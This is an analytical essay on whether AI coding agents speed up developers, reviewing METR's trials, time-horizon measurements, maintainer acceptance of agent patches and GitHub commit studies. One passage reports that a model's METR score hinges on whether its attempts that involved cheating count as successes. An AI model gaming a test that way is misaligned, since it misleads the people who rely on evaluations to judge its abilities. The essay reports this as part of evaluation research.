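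The rules allowed developers to work on several issues at once, but the maintainer of the browser program did them one at a time. This participant now sees more promise in writing detailed instructions for all nine AI-allowed tasks, starting an agent on each, and reviewing one agent's code while the others work. If an agent got stuck for half an hour, the developer would lose little time because they would be working on other tasks. This would remove much of the waiting and some of the supervision, but the developer would still have to review nine sets of changes.

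The trial is not pre-agentic by the definition used here, because its participants had an agent and used it on more than half of the AI-allowed issues. But it did not isolate the agent's effect. Random assignment allowed or banned all AI tools together, and developers also used chat on 48% of AI-allowed issues and code completion on the vast majority. In 16% of the usable AI-allowed recordings, they prompted no AI model. The 19% is an average over all these cases, so Demirer and colleagues overstate the result when they write that agentic tools reduced productivity by 19%. Their figure is also slightly off, since an uplift of 0.84 is a 16% fall in productivity.

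The trial's evidence about why developers slowed down is more useful for judging autonomous agents than its 19 percent figure, which does not directly estimate the size or direction of an agent's effect. A maintainer who knows the code well has less to gain from help, and someone has to notice when a change breaks an unwritten rule, however long the agent worked. The time this checking takes depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which was already changing during the trial.

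When the paper came out, one participant said they could accept that AI had slowed them down in February, but found it much harder to believe this of the models available at publication, which needed far less guidance. They warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. After repeating the trial with newer tools, METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

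## Does rapid improvement of the tools make early findings out of date?

The participant who warned against citing the slowdown three months later was relying on an argument that many programmers have since repeated:

1. Coding tools have improved greatly since the early studies.
2. The more a tool can do, the more time it saves.
3. Developers in the early studies lost time because their tools were weak.
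4. Developers therefore lose much less time now, and the early results no longer apply.

The essay *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* argues that rapid improvement has made early findings out of date. It accepts that the 19% figure is probably correct for the tools of early 2025, but argues that agents became far more dependable within about six weeks at the end of that year. It quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that agents had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". Karpathy had called the enthusiasm for agents exaggerated in October and still wrote 80% of his code by hand in November, but in December agents wrote 80% of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described a sudden improvement since December.

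These accounts are stronger evidence that the tools changed than that they save time. Developers in the METR trial also felt faster even though they were working more slowly, and the share of code an agent writes doesn't show how long its user spent on everything else. Brockman's company also sells one of the agents.

### How much have the tools improved?

The usual evidence for improvement is METR's time horizon, which expresses what an agent can do in terms of how long the same task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled programmers attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

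chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is called the 50% time horizon because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *H*. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the slowdown trial, at 60 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least a sixteenfold increase in a little over a year.

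The newer figure is much less certain than the older one, because the latest models solve most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours, runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

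A later result varies even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in AI can raise the time horizon a lot within that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was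 already above 30 minutes, which suggests that the rise since then reflects real improvement.

A 50% success rate is a low bar for an agent working unattended, and the horizons at 80% success are much shorter. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, no better than earlier models. On the curve above, those two figures imply a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, so nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

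METR's tasks are also tidier than most programming work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they are too unrealistic to show much about real jobs, and cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work. For example, none of the tasks involves working with other agents, and few penalise a single mistake heavily.

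*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential on tasks that a program can check, but that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for this task, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

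Agents are also improving on real work, but their measured performance there is much lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR had estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more that May.

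Naam finds a wider gap at 80% success. Agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives horizons 33 to 41 times as long.

Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for people who are new to the code, and an expert may finish the same task up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. The developers in the slowdown trial knew their projects well, so a fix that took one of them an hour might have taken a newcomer most of a day. An agent with a 60-minute horizon could therefore have found the trial's one-hour issues far too hard, while one with a 16-hour horizon would have a fair chance of completing them.

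### Would maintainers accept the code?

An agent saves a developer little if its code passes the tests but still needs rewriting. METR (2026) examined how often this happens using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's patch, or code change, passes the project's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects and asked them which of 296 patches they would merge. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

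The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate to adjust for differences of opinion between reviewers. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some broke other code or failed to fix the issue, and others were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

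Newer models' mistakes were less serious. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only code-quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. METR found weak evidence that scores from maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field when they were released. The study therefore doesn't show that the gap is growing.

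METR's study does not show that agents cannot write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. OpenAI notes that a project's automatic tests may also reject valid solutions because they were written for one particular fix, although METR found only one such issue among the 27 it checked.

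There is little comparable evidence on newer models. In a later METR experiment, agents tried to speed up a program that trains a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be added, though many were not very original. This was one person's estimate for an unusual project in which every idea has the same measurable goal, so it can't show whether acceptance has risen in general.

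METR suggests that the gap between code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept makes the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's issues, and people who read this as the share of real work an agent could do would have expected a speedup.

### When does a more reliable agent save time?

In an invented example, a fix takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, she discards its code and does the fix herself. If *p* is the agent's chance of success, the average time in minutes is:

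20 + (1 − *p*) × 60

If the agent has a 30% chance of success, the fix takes 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than it takes the developer by hand. At 80%, the average falls to 32 minutes. A more reliable agent can therefore go from slowing her down to saving her time, even if she and her project stay the same. The agent breaks even when its chance of success equals the time spent instructing and checking it divided by the time the fix takes by hand, which is one third in this case.

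The example also shows why time saved doesn't rise in proportion to the agent's ability. Even with an agent that never fails, she spends 20 minutes writing instructions and checking, a speed uplift of 3. To save more time, she has to write shorter instructions or check less, and she can only safely check less if she knows which changes are likely to be sound.

Some failures may be predictable. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Developers who can recognise in advance which tasks the model will fail save more time than its average success rate suggests. Without that ability, they have to check every change, including those that need no correction.

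### Did the early costs come from weak tools?

Weak tools caused some of the early difficulties. Developers in the slowdown trial had to reject output, and the maintainer of the browser program saw models get stuck in loops on simple problems. Better models should reduce both. But they do less to address the best-supported cause of the slowdown, the developers' familiarity with their own code, because an expert can still code quickly by hand however good the agent is.

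Other problems arise because the agent lacks information. Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can't obey a compatibility rule that a maintainer remembers but hasn't documented, unless it finds the rule in old discussions or a developer writes it down. METR's benchmark provides little evidence about how agents handle such gaps because its tasks are largely self-contained.

Total checking time can rise even when each change takes less time to check. Suppose a team used to check ten changes a week at 20 minutes each, and a better agent halves the checking time per change but produces three times as many changes. Reviewers then spend 300 minutes a week instead of 200. Finding out whether this has happened requires measuring review loads rather than the agent's ability.

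### The limit set by the rest of the job

People who think the early findings still matter often accept that the tools have improved. Their point is that faster coding can only save the time that coding takes. If coding takes a share *s* of the work and becomes *k* times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which originally described how much faster a computer runs when only part of it is sped up. The table applies it to a hypothetical project that takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent coding.

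| Coding speed | Coding hours | Other hours | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast | 15 | 70 | 1.18 |
| Ten times as fast | 3 | 70 | 1.37 |
| Instant | 0 | 70 | 1.43 |

Doubling coding speed gives a little over 40% of the largest possible gain in output, and going from ten times as fast to instant adds very little. On this reasoning, the size of an effect found with an early tool could stay roughly right even if the tool improves hugely. The gain could even shrink if faster coding creates more review. If instant coding adds 15 hours of review, the project takes 85 hours and output falls back to 1.18 times the original, the same as when coding speed doubles.

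Companies may also keep people in charge of steps that an agent could do. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that Mythos Preview's record on METR's benchmark won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. Firms that don't trust agents can therefore keep people in charge even after the technical reason for doing so is gone.

### Why the limit can move

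The calculation holds only if the other 70 hours don't change, but an agent that can write code can also run tests, search for the cause of a bug or comment on a colleague's pull request. If testing and review take 40 of those 70 hours and agents halve them, the project takes 50 hours and output doubles.

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are entering such work unevenly. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training but in only 25% of attempts to write code for running models after training. Neither figure measures code review, however, and METR's finding that models lag on judgement is a reason for caution, because a reviewer often has to decide whether a change is worth having as well as whether it works.

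METR's study of Anthropic offers some support for the view that the limit can move. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress in Anthropic's models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also concerns progress in models, which is a different outcome from released software.

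People also change how they work and what they work on. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When a developer runs several agents, the main limit becomes the developer's attention. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could have raised or lowered the measured success rates.

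A developer might also take on projects with more coding in them. If coding makes up 60% of a project, making the coding instant raises output by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.43. But that figure compares doing the project with an agent to doing it by hand, and without an agent she might never have started it because it wasn't worth the time. Her speed uplift on such projects would then overstate how much more valuable her output had become.

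AI coding tools have improved so much since early 2025 that a 19% slowdown, or any slowdown at all, is no longer a safe assumption for current agents. But the improvement in the tools isn't enough to estimate their current effect, which also depends on the work. Two teams with the same agent could get very different results if one spends most of its week coding and the other spends most of it checking changes to an old program. Finding the effect of newer tools requires measuring people at work again, which METR began doing in August 2025.

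## What happened when the trial was repeated with late-2025 tools?

In its second experiment, METR gave developers the latest AI tools but kept much of the original design. When METR described the results in February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

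More open-source developers were now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some participants ran several at once. But this experiment, like the first, didn't separate the effect of agents from that of other AI tools. Much of the work probably also predated the improvement programmers noticed in December 2025.

The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference or slowed them down a little.

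| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed uplift (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second experiment, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

People have misread these results in opposite ways. METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which could be taken for a slowdown. The review *Vibe Coding* states that the original group's estimate was "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% more time to 18% less. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, criticises posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, because METR considers the data unreliable. Those posts also confuse time saved with extra output, since taking 18% less time would mean producing 22% more.

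### Did AI help more than in the first trial?

METR estimated a slowdown for all 16 developers in the first trial and a speedup for the ten who returned. It doesn't give an earlier result for those ten alone, so the two estimates don't compare the same group. If the estimates were independent, time with AI relative to time without it would have fallen by 31%, with an interval of very roughly 5% to 50%. This suggests a real improvement, but the interval accounts only for chance, not for changes in which tasks developers submitted.

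A re-analysis of the first trial, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, gives another reason for caution. It assumes that the effect of AI varies as much as effects do across randomised trials in medicine and economics. If so, a repeat of the trial could find that tasks took anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if the tools hadn't changed. That range is probably too wide for a repeat that includes many of the same people, but the change METR found is well within it.

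METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in conversation. That is weak evidence, because developers in the first trial also believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

The small gain among new recruits is slightly surprising. One proposed cause of the original slowdown was that the projects were large and old, so we would expect the tools to help more on smaller, newer ones. But the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. METR's account also doesn't break down how developers spent their time, so we can't tell from it whether checking and waiting had become less of a problem.

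### Why METR considers the result unreliable

METR's main reason is that, by late 2025, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the evidence but was torn about returning, saying "I really like using AI!" METR believes the experiment is missing the developers who expect the most from AI.

Among developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. At least one developer had also withheld tasks from the first trial, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

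The lower pay probably also made developers more selective. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly give up on tasks that are slow by hand, the no-AI tasks they finish will be unusually quick, so AI will appear to save less time than it does.

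Working time also became harder to record. Suppose a developer runs two agents at the same time and, in an hour, finishes two tasks that would each have taken 50 minutes by hand. AI appears to have slowed her down by 20% if she records 60 minutes for each task, but to have saved her 40% if she splits the hour between them. METR considers this a less serious problem than the missing developers and tasks, but it mainly affects people who leave agents to work while they do something else, so the results are least reliable for the use closest to autonomous coding.

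### How withheld tasks can hide a speedup

In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. With AI, the whole list takes:

60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.50 = 77 hours

AI therefore saves 23% of the original 100 hours. But if she withholds the 40 tasks that benefit most from AI, the trial shows a saving of only 5%.

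For tasks of equal length, the size of the error is:

share of tasks withheld × (saving on withheld tasks − saving on submitted tasks)

Here that is 0.4 × (50 − 5), or 18 percentage points. A larger trial wouldn't fix this. If 10,000 developers all withheld the same kinds of task, the estimate would be very precise but still 5%.

The example is more extreme than METR's survey results. In the survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks, and some of them may have withheld only a few. If half the developers in the example each withheld the 40 tasks best suited to AI and the other half submitted everything, the trial would show a saving of about 16%. METR also thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. It doesn't report how many tasks were missing or how much time AI saved on them, so the estimate can't be reliably corrected.

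### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. The withheld tasks support this, because developers in the first trial could tell which issues suited AI. The tasks that developers withheld from the second experiment to avoid doing them without AI were therefore probably ones on which AI saved more time than average.

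The argument is weaker for developers who declined to take part. They may have liked AI or expected a lot from it without working much faster, as happened in the first trial.

Differences in the finished work could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers said that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI. METR doesn't say which condition produced better work. If developers wrote more tests with AI, the time comparison understates its benefit. But if a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 82 with AI, and the AI version needs another 20 minutes of tidying to reach the same standard, the apparent 18% reduction in time is actually a 2% increase.

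Agents also changed which tasks developers attempted. Some of the tasks that developers withheld from the trial may have been work that nobody would have done by hand. For example, an issue might take two hours to fix with AI and 20 without. If the fix is worth only five hours of the developer's time, she would not have attempted it without AI. With AI, she gains the equivalent of three hours (five hours of value minus two hours of work), not the 18 hours that a time comparison suggests. Including such tasks in the trial would raise the measured speedup by more than the gain in value.

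The missing tasks probably make the estimated time savings of 4% and 18% too low. But each estimate could also be too high by chance, so even if every bias made AI look less useful than it was, AI may have saved these developers less time than estimated. The estimates also don't show that the value of their work rose by a corresponding amount.

### How much did the effect vary?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) is an independent analysis of METR's published data that looks for differences between tasks and developers. TFD estimates that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, after adjusting for how long developers had expected each task to take without AI.

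Before random assignment, developers had also forecast how long each task would take with AI. TFD looked separately at tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour. AI reduced completion time by 12% on these tasks and 5% on the rest. The larger reduction where developers expected large savings fits METR's explanation.

But the one-hour threshold also separates long tasks from short ones. A forecast drop from 90 minutes to 30 counts as a large saving, while a drop from 50 minutes to 5 doesn't, even though it is proportionally larger. TFD chose the threshold partly because it produced a bigger difference, and gives no confidence intervals.

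TFD compared developers by fitting a model that estimates a separate effect for each person. The average saving was 7% and the largest was 25%. Models like this pull individual estimates towards the average, so that a few unusual tasks don't dominate someone's result. Even so, the highest estimate among dozens of people is probably partly due to luck.

TFD then estimates how large the effect would be if the missing work were included. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, that the missing tasks had the same extra benefit as those with a large forecast saving, and that the missing developers were like the one with the largest estimated effect. The result is a speedup of about 20%. TFD describes the calculation as a rough exercise that deliberately favours large effects, not a best guess. The assumption that half the tasks were missing is also hard to justify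 from METR's survey, since half of developers withholding some tasks doesn't mean that half of all tasks were missing.

The correction is much smaller under less generous assumptions. If half of all tasks were missing and AI saved 12% on them, the average saving would rise only from 6% to 9%. The true effect could be much larger only if the withheld tasks benefited far more than even the most promising ones in the data. Some may have, like the issue that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, but nobody knows how common such tasks were.

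### What could replace the experiment?

METR listed six approaches for future work. The table sets out the main advantage and drawback of each.

| Approach | What it improves | What it worsens or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Long projects don't fit |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold tasks | The task may not resemble participants' own work |
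| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and estimates are less precise |
| Observational data | Includes people who won't work without AI | No random control group |
| Questionnaires | Can ask about value as well as speed | People misjudge how much AI helps |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need for developers to give up AI | Doesn't measure people's productivity |

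METR had already helped run something close to a short, intensive trial. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), more than 100 coders each built one piece of software from scratch at a "man vs machine" hackathon. Giving up AI is easier for a single event than for half of several months' work. But a new program has no old code or unwritten rules, which are two of the proposed reasons why AI slowed experienced maintainers down.

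Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none removes most of the incentive to withhold particular tasks from the trial. But it would probably make recruitment harder, because someone who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to do all of it without AI. Such trials also can't compare the same developer's work with and without AI. The company trials of Copilot had this limitation, and they gave an imprecise estimate despite their size.

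Observational data can include the most enthusiastic users, but a record of work done with an agent doesn't show how long the same work would have taken by hand. The most detailed records may also be hard to publish. For example, Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

The other two approaches don't require anyone to work without AI, but neither measures AI's effect directly. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold increase in speed, far more than either experiment found. Tests of agents working alone don't depend on people's impressions, but they omit the time people spend giving instructions and checking the work. Kinniment and colleagues also acknowledge that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

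Bowley doubts that a controlled experiment is still practical now that everyone uses AI. He also points out that studying open-source contributors on individual tasks reveals little about teams that maintain software together. This limitation would remain even if METR solved its recruitment problem.

Researchers can avoid asking people to give up AI by comparing two AI tools. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people with a current model and then with its successor, though it acknowledges that the tasks people want to do may change between models. The design also can't show whether either model is faster than working by hand. A study described in RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* similarly compared Copilot with an agent called OpenHands. Twenty experienced Copilot users tried both, in random order, so differences in skill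 between people mattered less.

### Randomised studies of agents in 2026

METR's *研究笔记*, a list of its research notes up to 30 November 2026, includes no repeat of the experiment comparing work with and without AI. The latest entry describes a pilot that combines two of the ideas above by giving everyone the same task and comparing two models.

METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold uplift. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could withhold one from the study. Counting only active human time also makes it easier to measure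 work with an agent that runs unattended.

The pilot doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as by hand if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed on this task, but only 1.44 times as fast if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their normal speed. The task, making a script run faster, also has a clear numerical goal, so progress is easier to check than in much ordinary programming.

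*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment that did include people working without AI. Participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers in machine learning and social science by getting the original code to run. Those with an agent were about twice as fast, a statistically significant difference.

The true gain may have been larger, because 20% of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the work was done, while all the sessions with an agent finished in time. For example, suppose four sessions without AI take two hours each and another would take six. Stopping the long one at three hours lowers the average from 2.8 hours to 2.2. If sessions with an agent average 1.1 hours, the measured uplift is 2.0, while the true uplift is about 2.5.

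This is stronger evidence of a speedup than METR's second experiment, but for a narrower kind of work. Participants had to make existing code run, with published results to aim for, and didn't need to design a change that a maintainer would accept. Agents working alone are also very good at this kind of work. On a related benchmark of 39 tasks, the best agent solved all 39 and the next four each solved 38. Yet people working with an agent were only about twice as fast as people without one.

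Faster completion can also leave programmers knowing less about their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe with either an interactive agent or a restricted chatbot. The agent edited the students' files directly, while the chatbot offered only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines, so students using it still had to write most of the program themselves. The researchers chose the chatbot as the comparison partly because people often break the rules when a study bans AI.

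Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add three features using only the restricted chatbot. Former agent users did slightly better, mainly because they started with more complete programs, but they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

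The speed advantage doesn't carry over to current agents, because both tools used GPT-4.1, an older model. It also doesn't carry over to a comparison with normal chat, because an ordinary chatbot would have written more of the code. The loss of understanding may carry over more easily, because it comes from handing over the writing. Students who pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code less. Developers write even less of the code with an autonomous agent, so they may need to spend some of the time they save learning how the code works before they can review or extend it.

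## Do agents raise coding activity more than earlier tools did?

Agents seem to raise coding activity more than code completion did. Demirer and colleagues compared the tools in ordinary work using developers' GitHub records. They estimate that commits rose by 36% after developers adopted code completion and by 109% after they adopted interactive agents. Autonomous agents wrote additional commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output, so most of the increase from agents was in work that developers committed under their own names. Other trials are less useful for this comparison because METR's repeat of the slowdown trial could not separate agents from other AI tools, and the experiments that gave everyone the same task lasted only hours.

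### How the comparison works

The researchers needed to know when each developer started using a tool. For code completion, they used the date a developer subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool. For Copilot's agent mode, they took the date of first use from Microsoft's internal records. For Claude Code, they used a developer's first commit to CLAUDE.md, a file the agent reads at the start of each conversation. The cloud agents leave clearer traces because Copilot's agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex puts its name on the branches it creates.

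The commit estimates use about 14,000 adoptions of code completion and 121,000 of agents, and a developer who adopted two agents counts twice. The researchers match each adopter with a developer from a year earlier who had similar recent activity. They divide each person's weekly commits by that person's average before adoption, then subtract the match's ratio from the adopter's. Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 while her match goes from 5 to 6. The ratios are 2.5 and 1.2, so the estimated effect for this pair is 1.3, or 130%.

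Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is the average effect across weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment when they first get a tool. In the week of adoption, commits jumped by 87% for code completion and 259% for interactive agents. Most of their agent data end in early February 2026, so anyone who adopted an agent after early September 2025 had not reached week 21 and does not affect the preferred estimate.

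The estimates also leave out the weeks after a developer's last recorded commit. Someone who tries an agent for a month and then gives up coding drops out of the later averages instead of counting as zero. The same rule applies to the developers used for comparison, so it need not favour the agents. But it means the estimates describe people who kept coding.

Developers have no agent-written commits before they adopt an autonomous agent, so these commits need a different calculation. The researchers count the commits in the agent's pull requests and divide by the developer's earlier weekly output, without a comparison group.

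### The estimates by tool

The table shows the change in weekly commits as a percentage of what developers produced before adoption. Codex appears twice because its users' own commits count towards the interactive effect and the agent's commits towards the autonomous one.

| Tool | Whose commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion (Copilot, 2022) | Developer's | 61% | 40% | 36% |
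| Interactive agents, combined | Developer's | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Claude Code | Developer's | 186% | 140% | 199% |
| Copilot agent mode | Developer's | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| Codex | Developer's | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| Autonomous agents, combined | Agent's | 85% | 44% | 34% |
| Copilot cloud agent | Agent's | 53% | 37% | 42% |
| Codex | Agent's | 135% | 51% | 31% |

The three main estimates have standard errors below 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between code completion and interactive agents.

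The better-known figures of 40%, 140% and 180% are cumulative. They match the rounded sums of the separate effects: 36%, then 36 + 109 = 145%, then 145 + 34 = 179%. MIT Sloan still gave them in its September 2026 summary of the study. But the study didn't follow any group of developers from having no AI to having all three tools. The 36% comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and already made about 18 commits a week, while the other two effects come from people who adopted agents in 2025 and made about 6.

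Adding also assumes that all three percentages start from the same output. The effects of agents are relative to what developers produced just before they adopted one, and by 2025 many of them probably used code completion already. If all of them did, and it had raised their output by 36%, the gains would multiply:

1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) = 3.30

That is 230% more commits than with no AI, not 180%. The cumulative figure roughly indicates the size of the effect and is not a measured change.

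The split of the increase between interactive and autonomous agents is less certain than it appears in the table. Demirer and colleagues assume that an autonomous agent can add output only through its own commits, so they attribute any rise in the developer's own commits to interactive use. Consistent with this, people who adopted Copilot's cloud agent used interactive agents about five times as much afterwards. But if the cloud agent took over routine fixes and freed a developer to write something else, her extra commits would be counted in the interactive effect. Claude Code can also run unattended, but it doesn't leave a pull-request trace as cloud agents do, so the researchers treat all its users' commits as the developers' own. The 34% may therefore understate autonomous agents' contribution. The total increase for Codex users, about 125% more commits, does not depend on this split.

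The effect on coding activity varies as much between agent products as between generations of tools. Copilot's agent mode raised commits by 43%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 36% for code completion, while Claude Code's figure is more than four times as high. Some of that difference could come from how the researchers picked the groups. To count as a Claude Code user, a developer had to commit an instruction file, which suggests serious use. The Copilot group excludes anyone who also used Copilot's cloud agent, which probably removes some of the keenest users. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the tools or their users explain the difference.

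### Occasional and busy developers

Every tool had its largest proportional effect on people who had committed least. The researchers divided each sample into quarters by earlier activity.

| Quarter of developers | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active (under 1 commit a week) | 85% | 217% | 105% |
| Second | 26% | 113% | 35% |
| Third | 21% | 79% | 17% |
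| Most active (20 to 24 commits a week) | 21% | 62% | 7% |

The main estimates average these percentages over developers, so someone who makes one commit a fortnight counts as much as someone who makes twenty a week. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the difference with two developers, one who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but together they go from 101 commits to 112, an increase of about 11%. (The paper gives 5%, because it divides the average increase by the two developers' combined output.)

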